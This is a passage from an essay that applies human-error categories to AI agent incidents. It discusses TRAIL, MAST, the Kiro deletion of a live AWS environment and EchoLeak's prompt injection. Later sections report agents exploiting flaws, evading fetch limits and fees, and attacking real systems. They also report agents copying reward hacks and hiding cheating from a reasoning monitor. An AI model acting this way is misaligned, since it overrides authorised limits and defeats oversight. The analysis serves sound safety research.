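Coding only the person's errors creates the opposite problem. In *Identifying Human Failure Events (HFEs) in the Context of Aviation Incidents*, Jafarli and Al-Douri analysed the 2019 crash of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302. Software on the Boeing 737 MAX relied on a single sensor, which was faulty and caused the software to push the nose down repeatedly. The pilots' training had not covered this software. The researchers identified 13 crew failures of seven types: nine in taking action, three in making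 decisions and one in gathering information.

These codes could help an airline improve training, for example on reducing engine power before trying to move a stiff control wheel by hand. But none of them covers the software or the sensor, so a table of the results would make the accident look like a series of crew errors. Jafarli and Al-Douri acknowledge that future work should also define failure modes for AI systems. The software on the 737 MAX was conventional automation, but the same gap would distort an analysis of an accident that involved AI.

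Hindsight makes this worse, because people often learn whether advice was right only after acting on it. Kirwan points out that a court could ask a pilot why they followed faulty advice or ignored good advice. An analyst who starts from the acceptance grid also knows whether the advice was right, which the pilot may not have known when deciding.

Investigators can use both kinds of code if they collect the right evidence. They should assign the interaction codes first, because these need less inference and show which controls were missing. They should add a code for the person's error only if they have evidence of what that person saw, knew and intended. According to Wang and colleagues, neither incident database records how autonomous the system was, how many actions it took after the last human input, whether it had to ask for approval, or whether anyone could undo the result. A company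 could log all of these automatically. To tell a slip from a mistake, it would also need to record what the person had decided before seeing the advice, or ask them soon afterwards.

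## Coding the failures of AI agents

A pharmacist who approves a wrong dose leaves no record of what she was thinking. An AI agent may leave something closer to such a record, because many agents write out a plan before they act, and the software around them can log every input and command. If the company running the agent kept the logs and will share them, coders can check some of what they would have to infer about a person.

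### A framework modelled on accident investigation

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, designed a framework around such records. They took human factors methods as their model and cite HFACS as an example from aviation. Like HFACS, the framework treats an incident as the end of a chain of causes, which it sorts into three groups:

- **System factors** are features of the agent that stay the same from one use to the next. They include its training data, the feedback it received in training, the learning methods, the system prompt (standing instructions from the developer) and the scaffolding (code that passes information to the model and carries out its commands).
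- **Contextual factors** belong to the particular job. Examples are vague instructions, tools that fail or allow too much, and false or outdated information.
- **Cognitive errors** are flaws in how the agent handles its inputs. They can occur in observation, understanding, decision-making or action execution.

Cognitive errors are the causes closest to the incident, as unsafe acts are in HFACS. But the framework has no level for supervisors or senior management, and no category for errors by the person who set the agent to work. An analyst who wants to include those people also needs HFACS or a similar framework.

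The groups can overlap. Suppose a hidden instruction on a web page causes an agent to send the user's private details to a stranger. The hidden text is a contextual factor, and the weak filter that let it through is a system factor. An analyst who records both can identify two remedies, blocking the site and improving the filter. Where a single factor could go in either group, Ezell and colleagues advise choosing the one that best helps find a remedy. This is sensible within one investigation, but across many, analysts with different remedies in mind could code the same fact differently, and their totals would not be comparable.

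### Four errors in one coding task

Ezell and colleagues illustrate the cognitive errors with a hypothetical coding agent that has to add payments to a website through Stripe, a payment-processing company. The table lists their four examples, the records that would test each one, and the nearest category of human error.

| Function | What the agent gets wrong | Records to check | Nearest human category |
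|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | It overlooks an endpoint (an address where the site accepts requests) and plans a duplicate | The files it opened and the text that reached the model | Skill-based error (attention) |
| Understanding | It misses that subscriptions need repeated billing, and writes no code for this | The user's request and the reasoning trace | Knowledge-based mistake |
| Decision-making | It builds its own form for card details, although Stripe's ready-made components carry less security risk | The reasoning trace, to see whether it considered them | Decision error (poor choice) |
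| Action execution | It leaves out code for handling errors | The plan and the finished code | Lapse if the plan included this code, mistake if it did not |

A log can show whether the file with the overlooked endpoint ever reached the model, just as eye-tracking can show whether a radiologist ever looked at a missed tumour. If the file did not reach the model, a model that reads more carefully would miss the endpoint too, and the developer should change how the agent searches the code. If it did, the error was in how the model handled the file.

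The category "action execution" covers more than slips. If an agent's plan never included error handling, the agent carried out the plan correctly, but the plan was incomplete. Reason made the same point about people when he listed the ways someone can omit a step.

### Which records each judgement needs

Ezell and colleagues also list the records that bear on each group of causes.

| Record | What it helps to identify |
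|---|---|
| Users' prompts, and outside information such as web pages | Contextual factors |
| Details of the tools, including their state, errors and access requirements | Contextual factors |
| Logs from the scaffolding, system documentation and records of changes | System factors |
| Reasoning traces, the model's responses and actions, and timestamps | All three groups |

They count users' prompts as evidence only of contextual factors. That seems too narrow, because an investigator can't tell whether an agent misunderstood a request without reading the request.

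EchoLeak, a flaw that security researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows why the records matter. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data. Copilot may have failed to distinguish those instructions from the user's requests, which would be an error of understanding, or distinguished them and complied anyway, which would be an error of decision-making. Public accounts of the flaw fit both explanations. Labelling the source of each piece of text might correct the first error but would do little to correct the second.

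Ezell and colleagues want every incident report to give the exact model version, the tools involved and a redacted log where possible, with fuller logs available to investigators on request. These logs may not be kept for long. In 2025 Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI let approved customers opt for no storage. The Amazon outage discussed below became public about two months after it happened, when a log kept for 30 days would already have been deleted.

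Ezell and colleagues use psychological-sounding names for the cognitive errors but say that they do not assume human-like cognition. They define these errors as observable flaws in an agent's outputs or behaviour, and warn that the four functions may not closely match how an agent works. Under this definition, "it misunderstood subscriptions" is shorthand for "its code billed a subscriber only once".

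The shorthand can still suggest what to test. Some models refuse a harmful request in plain English but comply when someone encodes it in base64, which represents data as letters and digits. Some perform a task well in English but fail at it in another language. Ezell and colleagues treat both as failures of understanding, in which the model responds differently to inputs that mean the same thing. A developer who notices the pattern could try other rewordings before users find them. Reasoning traces help diagnose such failures, although they do not always reflect how the model reached its answer.

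The framework remains a proposal. Ezell and colleagues illustrate it with cases but do not test whether separate analysts would choose the same codes.

### Schemes built from agents' logs

Other researchers built their schemes from the failures they found in logs of agents at work. One of the best known is MAST, which Cemri and colleagues published in 2025 in *Why do multi-agent LLM systems fail?* It concentrates on reasoning and on coordination between agents. Its dataset labels each run with the types of failure that occurred but not the steps where they happened, so an analyst can use it to count failures but not to locate them.

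*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) labels errors in the individual steps of an agent's run. It divides them into three areas: reasoning, system execution, and planning and coordination. The categories draw on earlier research into how language models and agents fail, and people working in the AI industry commented on them. Four annotators with experience in software engineering and debugging labelled 148 runs, in which agents either searched the web or repaired software, and marked 841 errors.

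About 42 per cent of these were formatting errors or failures to follow instructions. The researchers had given the software agent extra restrictions, such as limits on output length, to provoke errors, so this rate does not reflect normal use. Failures of the surrounding system, such as a service that stopped responding, were rare but often hard to recover from.

In *Diagnosing with Insights* (September 2026), Bi, Gao and colleagues derived ten failure modes from their own analysis of failed runs and from earlier schemes, including MAST. Four are reasoning failures, such as using irrelevant context. Three are control flow failures, in which the agent repeats steps, stops too early or carries on after finishing. The other three are action failures, such as calling a tool incorrectly.

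#### How well coders agree

The evidence on TRAIL and on the scheme of Bi and colleagues is not comparable with the kappa values for HFACS. For TRAIL, reviewers checked 63 runs and revised the labels on 5.6 per cent of the logged operations in the software tasks and 5.3 per cent in the web tasks. Deshpande and colleagues describe this as high agreement. But the reviewers were revising existing labels rather than coding from scratch, and they may have accepted some labels they would not have chosen themselves.

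The percentages also include operations with no error, which are easy to agree on. In the main dataset, only 575 of 1,987 operations contained an error. If the reviewed runs had a similar share, and the reviewers changed only operations with errors, they changed nearly a fifth of the operations with errors.

Bi and colleagues avoided the problem by creating the failures themselves. They took successful runs, inserted a known failure into each, and checked the results by hand, which left 303 examples. Diagnostic software can be tested against these examples because the inserted failure determines the correct label, rather than a coder's opinion. However, the method does not show whether two people would agree about a failure that arose naturally.

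Coders can also agree on what went wrong but disagree on which step to mark as the failure. Who&When, an older dataset, generally marks the first mistake in a run. Bi and colleagues' diagnostic software selects the failure that best explains the final result, which was often a later step in the same chain. Analysts need to agree on a convention before they compare codes, or they may record a difference in convention as a disagreement about causes.

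Language models have not yet removed the need for human coders. When Bi and colleagues asked GPT-5.1, a model from November 2025, to diagnose the 303 runs directly, it identified the right step in 4 per cent of them and the right type of failure in 18 per cent. Their software, which breaks a run into structured steps and uses the same model to check for each type of failure separately, raised these figures to 31 and 46 per cent. The score for type is generous because it counts an answer as correct if any of several suggested types matches. Newer models may do better.

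#### Which categories match human ones

| Category for agents | Nearest human category | Where the match breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| Action mismatch (Bi and colleagues): the action contradicts the preceding reasoning | Slip | It assumes that the written reasoning was the plan |
| Context miss (Bi and colleagues): the agent overlooks information it already has | Lapse | It also covers unsupported conclusions, which are closer to mistakes |
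| Incorrect problem identification (TRAIL): the agent misunderstands the task | Mistake | The instructions may have been ambiguous |
| Failure to follow instructions (both schemes) | Slip, lapse, mistake or violation | It describes only the visible form |
| Step loop and premature termination (Bi and colleagues) | Slip, lapse or mistake | They also describe visible form, like Hollnagel's "repeating an action" |
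| Rate limiting and authentication errors (TRAIL) | None | They are conditions, which HFACS would place in the technological environment |

One of TRAIL's examples shows how easily a slip can be classified as a mistake. An agent wrote that it would call a second agent to do a search, but its code only printed the task description, and no search took place. This looks like a slip, since the action differed from the stated plan, and it would be an action mismatch under the scheme of Bi and colleagues. TRAIL's annotators labelled it a tool selection error, which TRAIL groups under decision-making. A developer who relied on that label might try to improve how the agent chooses its tools, although it had already chosen the right one.

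"Insufficient context", another of the ten modes, is even odder because it applies when an agent correctly reports that it lacks necessary information. A nurse who correctly reported that a prescription was incomplete would not have made an error. Ezell and colleagues' framework handles this better by treating the missing information as a contextual factor.

### The Kiro outage: what happened

Amazon launched Kiro, its coding agent, in July 2025. That December, an interruption affected Cost Explorer, a tool that Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers use to track their spending. Two accounts of the cause appeared in February 2026.

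The *Financial Times* based its account on four people familiar with the matter. According to The Decoder's summary of that account, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, engineers had allowed Kiro to make certain changes. The agent decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let an AI agent resolve an issue without intervening, and that the result was "entirely foreseeable".

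In its public reply, Amazon called the cause user error, blamed "misconfigured access controls," and denied that AI was responsible. It described the event as extremely limited, affecting one service in one of its 39 regions, and said no customer had contacted the company about it. PC Gamer quotes a version of the statement that identifies the "user" as an AWS employee.

The accounts overlap more than one would expect from the argument about them. Amazon accepted that an AI tool was involved but told CRN that this was a coincidence (*AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*). It told the *Financial Times* that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Its public reply does not address whether Kiro deleted the environment. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, gives more detail than the newspaper, describing a teardown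 and replacement using CloudFormation, AWS's service for building systems from templates.

Neither side is neutral. Amazon sells agentic tools, so, as GeekWire points out, stories about outages caused by AI are particularly unwelcome. The newspaper's sources are anonymous, and some may have had grievances.

The *Financial Times* also reported an earlier outage involving another Amazon coding assistant. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in the company. Too little is known about this earlier event to code it, so it should be left out of the analysis.

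### Coding the outage

Five events or conditions could have contributed. The table uses HFACS to code the people and the organisation, and Ezell and colleagues' framework to code the agent.

| Causal event | Code on Amazon's account | Code on the newspaper's account |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer let Kiro change a live system | Unsafe act, type unknown | Unsafe act: decision error |
| Kiro deleted and recreated the environment | None, since any tool or person could have done the same | Cognitive error: decision-making (provisional) |
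| The engineer's role allowed more than expected | Error by whoever set up the role, and a precondition: technological environment | Contextual factor: excessive tool access |
| No second person approved the change | Organisational influence: operational process | The same, or a violation by the engineer |
| Amazon gave its AI tools the operator's permissions | Not mentioned | Organisational influence: operational process |

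The label "user error" does not specify what kind of error the engineer made. Amazon says Kiro asks for authorisation before it takes any action, unless the user configures it differently. The engineer may have read the request to delete the environment and judged it safe, which would be a decision error, or clicked "approve" out of habit, which would be a slip. Or the engineer may have told Kiro in advance not to ask, which would be a decision error if the rules allowed it and a violation if they did not. The senior employee's remark about not intervening fits this third possibility best. A log of Kiro's settings and approvals would narrow the possibilities, and an interview would help distinguish between those that remained.

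The newspaper's sources say that Kiro judged deletion to be the best course, so the provisional code for its act is decision-making. Other codes remain possible. Kiro may have had no information that the environment was live (a contextual factor), or it may have overlooked that information (observation). It may have treated deletion as harmless because it was going to rebuild everything (understanding). It may also have meant to delete a test copy and named the wrong target (action execution), which would be closest to a human slip. The reasoning trace and the commands could help to distinguish these possibilities.

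None of Bi and colleagues' ten failure modes fits the provisional code well. Kiro's deletion of the environment matched its reported reasoning, so it was not an action mismatch. It was a failure to follow instructions only if someone had told Kiro not to delete anything. No category clearly covers a destructive choice that is consistent with the agent's plan and breaks no instruction.

Amazon's phrase "user error" may cover the actions of two different people, the engineer who was using Kiro and whoever gave that engineer's role more permissions than intended, perhaps an administrator months earlier. If so, the misconfiguration was a latent failure, and the engineer may not have known about it. The phrase "broader permissions than expected" suggests that nobody had noticed it.

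Reports differ on why no second person approved the change, and the reason affects the code. The Decoder says that the engineers did not need a second person's approval, although such changes would normally require it, and Techzine says much the same. Futurism says that the engineers did not require approval, "going against typical protocol". If the system let the change through without requiring a second approval, the gap was organisational. If the engineers knew that they needed approval and went ahead without it, they committed a violation. If managers tolerated the practice, the violation would be routine, and the analyst would also have to look at supervision.

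After the outage, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. This suggests that approval had been customary but not enforced, at least for this kind of access, so the organisational code is the safer choice.

According to the newspaper's sources, AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. This organisational policy deserves its own code because it would matter even if every role were set up correctly. An engineer may need permission to delete a live system in an emergency, but an agent fixing a routine fault may not. Gizmodo adds that Amazon pushed its staff to use Kiro instead of rival tools. That is weak grounds for a code, since nobody has shown that the pressure affected how this engineer used the agent.

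### Was it "not AI"?

Amazon mainly argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. Gizmodo replies that a person could have made the same error, but in this case an AI agent did. Both statements can be true. The outage would not have happened if the role had been narrower or, by the newspaper's account, if Kiro had chosen a less drastic repair, so naming one cause does not rule out the other.

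Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. That could be right, and it would be relevant to whether the company should use them, but an overall error rate does not show what caused this outage.

The "user error" label is easy to misread in the same way as the "critical reason" that crash investigators assign. Quinn scornfully objects that the label puts the blame on engineers to protect a product. He admits that he has not used Kiro at scale, but the coding supports part of his complaint. At least two of the five causal events, the missing approval and the permissions given to AI tools, concern decisions that the engineer probably did not make.

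### How the label changes the remedy

| Main code | Remedy | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer's decision error | Retrain staff on when to supervise an agent | Training does little for someone who approves a command out of habit |
| Agent's decision-making error | Change the model, or instruct it to avoid destructive repairs | The model may still choose one in an unfamiliar situation |
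| Excessive permissions | Give the agent its own role, with no power to delete live systems | Some repairs need that power, and someone may misconfigure a role again |
| Missing approval | Block the change until a second person approves it | A hurried reviewer may approve it without checking |

Retraining and changing the model both depend on disputed codes. For example, if Kiro had no information that the environment was live, a more cautious model might still delete it. Instructions to a model are also weaker than controls outside it. Andrew Cornwall, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told TechTarget that "AI guardrails are suggestions rather than hard boundaries".

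Narrower permissions would have prevented the deletion whether the engineer was careless or Kiro reasoned badly. Enforced approval is nearly as robust, provided that the reviewer sees exactly what the agent is about to delete and which customers depend on it. Without that information, automation bias could affect the reviewer as easily as the engineer. When the evidence cannot settle how to code a failure, a company should start with the remedies that work under every plausible code.

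Amazon's measures included mandatory peer review and, according to The Decoder, staff training. The Decoder finds these hard to reconcile with a claim of simple user error. They fit the claim about access controls, since peer review is itself a control on access. But a company that blamed only one employee's mistake would have had little reason to change the rule for everyone. Quinn objects that peer review requires staff, and Amazon had been laying off thousands of employees.

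### An outage that began with bad advice

A few weeks later, Amazon disputed another report, this time about its shopping site. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, describes four serious incidents in one week, including six hours in which shoppers could not check out. Amazon replied that only one of the recent incidents had involved AI tools and that AI-written code had caused none of them. In that case, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon nevertheless called the cause "unrelated to AI", because its systems had let the team's error spread further than it should have.

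As Amazon describes it, the incident needs at least four codes. The outdated wiki is a contextual factor. The tool drew a wrong conclusion from it, which is an error of understanding and matches almost word for word an item on Ezell and colleagues' list, drawing conclusions from misleading information. The engineer accepted the wrong advice, which is over-reliance, though nobody outside Amazon knows whether the engineer could have checked it. The systems that let the error spread are a latent failure, the only one of these codes unrelated to AI.

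Each code again suggests a different repair. Amazon could correct the wiki, have the tool show the age of the pages behind its advice, ask engineers to confirm advice from old pages, or limit how far a single change can spread. Amazon said it had updated its internal guidance. Roytburg, citing documents obtained by CNBC, reports a plan to add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the site. Amazon denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. Both could be true if the friction took a form other than approvals, such as extra automatic tests.

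Roytburg also relays a *Financial Times* claim that an internal document had at first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back months. Someone removed the reference before the meeting where managers were to discuss the outages. A coder working from the final version would have had no reason to assign a code for AI.

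## Where machine errors do not fit the human categories

The term "understanding", when applied to an AI agent's error, is borrowed from human psychology, and Ezell and colleagues warned that such psychological functions may not match how an agent works. Whether borrowing the term does harm depends on what the category is for. Investigators use categories of human error to decide what evidence to look for, and designers use them to decide which remedies are likely to work. A human category fits a machine error to the extent that it still serves these two purposes.

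### What could stand in for intention

Investigators can tell a slip from a mistake by asking a pharmacist what she meant to do. When a model makes the error, they need something other than a stated intention to compare it with.

| Stand-in for intention | The error looks like a slip if | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The user's instruction | The output departs from it | A model that misread the instruction would also depart from it, and that is closer to a mistake |
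| The model's written plan | The action departs from the plan | The written plan may not be what produced the action |
| The model's other answers to the same question | It usually gets the question right | This shows what the model can do, not what it was about to do |

Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, used a model's other answers. They wanted to separate questions whose answers a model lacks from questions it can answer but sometimes gets wrong. Their test has two steps:

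1. **Ask a trivia question six times in a neutral format.** If the right answer never appears, count it as missing. If it appears every time, count it as known. Set aside everything in between.
2. **Ask the known questions again with different text around them.** A wrong answer now is an error despite knowledge.

The added text ranged from a request for factual answers to a series of wrong answers to other questions. Three small models gave wrong answers to 4 to 24 per cent of the questions they had previously answered correctly all six times. Even the request for factual answers led to errors. One model had named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but then changed its answer to "Arctic fox".

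This resembles the speaker in Norman's collection who said "Lick Observatory" while picturing Palomar. The distinction also helps in choosing a remedy. When the researchers added an instruction to be factual despite any problems in the text, it corrected between 9 and 51 per cent of the errors made despite knowing the answer, but only about 1 to 3 per cent of those made without knowing it, where the model needs a source in which to look the answer up.

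Machine errors still do not fully match human slips. One of the added texts described a student called Bob, who only needed to pass a test and would try his best to answer, so a wrong answer could have been an accurate imitation of him. Six right answers show only what a model usually produces, whereas the speaker could say which observatory he meant.

Much newer models show a similar gap between what they can do and what they do every time. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy, grouped into 136 families of four close variants. Each model answered every question six times. The five best models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time on a single attempt, but their average chance of answering all four variants in a family correctly four times each was 86 per cent. They rarely lacked the ability altogether,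 since each could answer at least one question in every family.

Repeating a question is a rough test of whether an error is a slip or the result of a wrong plan. People who make a slip usually get the task right the next time, but people with a wrong plan repeat the error until something corrects them. By this test, the models' errors were mixed. On average, about half of the shortfall on the strict measure came from questions that a model failed on all six attempts, and half from questions it failed only sometimes. The test does not show why a model fails repeatedly, which could be because it uses a wrong method or misreads an image.

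### A correct rule and the wrong decision

An agent's written plan can be a better guide to its actions than to its reasoning. In a study by Yufeng Wang (2026), *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, language models played Texas Hold'em poker. In one part of it, the agent had to write down its estimated chance of winning (*e*), the pot odds (*o*), the rule and its decision before it acted. Pot odds measure the price of staying in the hand:

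*o* = amount to call ÷ (pot + amount to call)

Under the rule, the agent should fold if *e* < *o*, raise if *e* > *o* + 0.05, and otherwise call (match the current bet). In one hand, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave *e* as 0.42 and *o* as 0.167. It restated the rule, which required a raise because 0.42 is more than 0.217, but then decided to call because of the hand's "marginal strength".

Haiku's action contradicted its written decision only 0.7 per cent of the time. In 218 of the 653 errors that Wang could trace, the decision itself did not follow the rule. The others came from poor estimates of the chance of winning or were close calls. In 99.5 per cent of the 218 cases, Haiku was more cautious than the rule. If it had merely been bad at comparing two numbers, it should have erred in both directions.

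These errors look like slips because the agent had the right rule in front of it and did something else. Their consistent direction does not rule this out, since human slips also tend towards habit. But Haiku gave reasons and its action followed from them, unlike a driver who misses the turning for the fish store. This makes the errors closer to failures to apply a good rule, which James Reason grouped with rule-based mistakes.

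Adding the rule to the prompt did not reliably improve play in any of the three models tested, although teaching a rule is the usual remedy for not knowing it. Telling Haiku to apply the rule mechanically worked better, cutting these errors from 13.9 to 6.8 per cent of decisions. Where strict compliance matters, a designer could have ordinary software compare the two numbers.

The pattern varies between models. For DeepSeek-Reasoner, these made up only 8 per cent of the errors that Wang could trace. Both models are older, and newer ones may behave differently. The rule is also crude, so calling may sometimes have been the better play. The study measures whether the agent followed its stated rule, not how well it played.

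When software in the study guessed Haiku's decision from phrases in its free-text reasoning, Haiku seemed to contradict itself 26 per cent of the time. The reasoning often mentioned options that Haiku went on to reject, and the software mistook these for the decision. Coders who want to compare an agent's plan with its action should therefore have the agent state its decision on a separate line.

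### Practice, attention and fatigue

Training is the closest thing a model has to the practice behind human skill-based errors, and it can produce something like a capture error. In 8 per cent of the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues collected, the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise, instead of using the detail that the question had changed. *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) gives a similar example, in which models guess familiar place names such as "America" when the question is about a less familiar place.

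Norman thought that skilled people make more slips than beginners, but in a study by Kelly and colleagues, the least capable models made most of the errors that look like slips. Of the 132 cases in which a model went wrong while carrying out a simple text procedure, 111 came from the smallest models. In 42 of the 132, the model worked out the right result step by step and then gave a different final answer. These are among the clearest slips in the study, because the response shows the correct working alongside the wrong answer.

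Human attention has two possible counterparts in models. Schneier and Sanders point out that some models find facts at the beginning and end of a long document more reliably than facts in the middle. Models also vary in how much reasoning they do before answering, which users can often set. Raising this setting from low to high for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon increased its score on the strict measure for mathematical and symbolic tasks from 55 to 98 per cent. A manager has no such setting for a nurse's attention, though reducing interruptions may help.

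Fatigue does not seem to have a counterpart in machines. A released model's parameters stay the same however many questions it answers, so limiting its working hours would not reduce its errors. Long conversations can change an agent's behaviour, but the conversation's content causes the change.

### Misreading a clear picture

Pilots' perceptual errors usually happen in poor conditions, but models also misread pictures that people find clear. Visual perception errors made up 73 per cent of the wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam*. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path (31 per cent) and miscounting objects (23 per cent). One question shows several coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front are not steaming.

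Different tasks were difficult for people and models. On the candidate questions, people scored highest on vision (84 per cent) and lowest on mathematical and symbolic tasks (76 per cent). The models scored 83 per cent on vision and 98 per cent on mathematical and symbolic tasks. The models' figures cover only the questions kept after later checks, so the order of the categories is more informative than the percentages. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a separate set of 2,876 visual questions chosen to be easy for people, also revealed consistent weaknesses in models.

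The 73 per cent does not describe AI errors in general, because more than half of the questions included an image and Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model got wrong. An AI model also assigned the causes, although a second one found almost the same share. The best model in the study, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, had a much smaller weakness in vision than most, scoring 90 per cent on the strict measure for vision and 98 per cent for mathematical and symbolic tasks.

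The remedies that work for people mostly fail here. Better light and clearer print can do little for a picture that is already clear, and more reasoning raised Gemini 4 Carbon's strict score for vision only from 67 to 70 per cent. Partly hidden objects, such as keys bunched on a ring, may be an exception. They featured in 16 per cent of the failed cases, and a second photograph from another angle might help a model as it would a person.

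A pilot who experiences an illusion can check the altimeter, but a model that answers directly from an image has nothing else to check. A designer can add a second source of information, such as a scale under a bin of parts, for the assistant to compare with the camera image. An analyst could then tell whether the assistant misread the image or ignored the scale.

### Agents that break rules

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four kinds of action that its Claude models took during tests and internal use. The models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around a token or fee to reach data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits in their own tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic judged the impact minimal. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took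 unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that in one case Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a tip about a homicide, writing, "I may have information regarding this case."

These actions would be violations only if they were wilful. Most people would understand a fee as a rule against taking the data for free, but a model may process it as another technical obstacle. The false tip could also be a mistake, if the model treated the police website as part of a test. Outsiders cannot determine whether the actions were wilful, because Anthropic withheld details of each case, partly to protect the organisations involved.

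The rule is easier to identify in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026). About 20,000 AI agents worked on programming problems that included a faulty test. Correct code failed the test, and the instructions forbade the trick that would pass it. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. In the first experiment, 7 per cent of agents working alone cheated.

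Other agents worked in teams and could read a record of their teammates' code, marked "accepted" or "rejected". Of those who saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work.

This looks like a routine violation, so an investigator using HFACS would examine what accepted the first cheat, here an automated check. That would be useful, because copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent when Vaid added a line to the record stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance.

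Enforcement was still less effective than the human category would suggest. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34 per cent of the agents who saw them in the record went on to cheat. Vaid suggests that agents may learn from the record how to cheat, as well as infer that cheating is allowed, since a teammate's cheat was the only code that passed the faulty test. If so, a team should keep rejected cheats out of the shared record and, above all, repair the test.

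Cheating was not universal. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The experiments covered only programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, so the rates are weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary use.

### Whether a violation was wilful

An agent that breaks a written ban may not have done so knowingly. Some of Vaid's agents read, along with the ban, a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Of the agents that read this sentence and worked alone, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents that did not read it and worked in teams with an empty record. An agent might have thought the sentence overrode the ban, which would make its error a mistake about the rules.

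Vaid looked for signs of this inside a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, using a probe, which is a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity. The probe scored an agent working alone at 0 and an agent told that cheating was allowed at 1. Agents that saw an accepted cheat scored 0.49, and agents that saw the same cheat without a label scored 0.35. The margins of error overlap, so the difference is uncertain. A score near the middle also makes it hard for a coder to choose between a mistake and a violation.

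Agents often cited the acceptance as their reason for copying, but reasoning traces are weaker evidence than they look because they can omit what actually influenced a model. Vaid describes a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues in which developers used a monitor to detect cheating in agents' reasoning, then made its verdicts part of the training reward. Under strong training pressure, the agents kept cheating but wrote reasoning that hid it. An agent whose trace mentions no shortcut may therefore still have taken one, and done so deliberately.

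In July 2026, Anthropic reported, based on the models' traces, that Claude models had attacked real systems during security tests because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. It withdrew that explanation in September, concluding that it should not have made strong claims about what the models believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

The company's investigators then restarted a model from a chosen point in the record, edited the evidence it saw, and observed whether its actions changed. Clearer signs that the systems were real made no meaningful difference to Claude Mythos 5, which stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked significantly less often when the investigators added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

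Such re-runs offer a practical test of whether an error was "wilful". If correcting the agent's information stops the behaviour, the error was closer to a mistake, and better information is a sensible remedy. If the behaviour continues, it is closer to a violation, and the developer should change the training or block the action. Even then, "violation" may be too strong for these cases, because the instructions had not specified which systems were off limits.

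Investigators can re-run an AI agent from a chosen moment, which they can't do with a pilot, so in this respect machines are easier to investigate than people. Re-runs can also show how an agent usually behaves. A third Claude model stopped its attack once it concluded that the systems were real, but it continued in most of the re-runs, so the original run alone made it seem more restrained than it usually was.

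A re-run is a new event, and a model may respond to the editing as well as to the facts. Anthropic was also investigating its own products, and it has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models.

### Whether AI errors are random and confident

Schneier and Sanders argue that AI errors are harder to anticipate than human ones. People tend to go wrong at the edge of their knowledge, so someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong too, and may admit they don't know calculus. In early 2025, Schneier and Sanders thought language models' errors were spread almost evenly across subjects, and that the models were as confident when wrong as when right.

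Kelly and colleagues' results contradict the first claim across subjects, because the errors were concentrated in vision. The results fit the claim better among close variants of one question. Gemini 4 Carbon had a 93.8 per cent chance of answering an average question correctly on all four attempts. If its failures on the four variants in a family were unrelated, it would get them all right 0.938⁴ = 77.4 per cent of the time. The actual figure was only slightly higher, at 80.5 per cent, so failing one variant was a weak sign that it would fail the others.

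An instructor who watches a learner driver make three good left turns can be fairly sure of the fourth. A developer who tests an AI system on three versions of a task learns less about the next one, and so should test the exact task the system will perform, many times.

Confidence now depends heavily on the model. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026) asked 14 models 3,000 questions that they should have struggled to answer. Some were about people who did not exist or events that happened after the model's training data ended. Others asked for obscure facts or for a detail blacked out of a document. Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 4.5 Haiku declined to answer or hedged 86 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.4-mini did so 28 per cent of the time. The newer model in each pair differed little from the older one.

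Şenol and colleagues ran the models without extended reasoning, so the figures may not apply to models that reason first. Compared with human coding of a sample, their automatic labels also exaggerated the differences between models. But the gap between models is large enough that it is hard to say language models in general are confident when they are wrong.

Hedging is a useful warning only if a model hedges less often when it is right. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Anthropic's models hedged in 39 per cent of the failed cases examined, Google's in 14 per cent and OpenAI's in 7 per cent. The researchers did not measure hedging in correct answers, so an Anthropic model's hedge could signal an error or just be its usual style.

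### Which human safeguards still work

Of the safeguards designed for human error, checks on the result transfer best to machine error because they do not depend on how the error happened. Schneier and Sanders mention hospitals that count surgical instruments after an operation. The count reveals a missing clamp whether a surgeon or a robot left it behind. Undo commands and narrow permissions have the same advantage.

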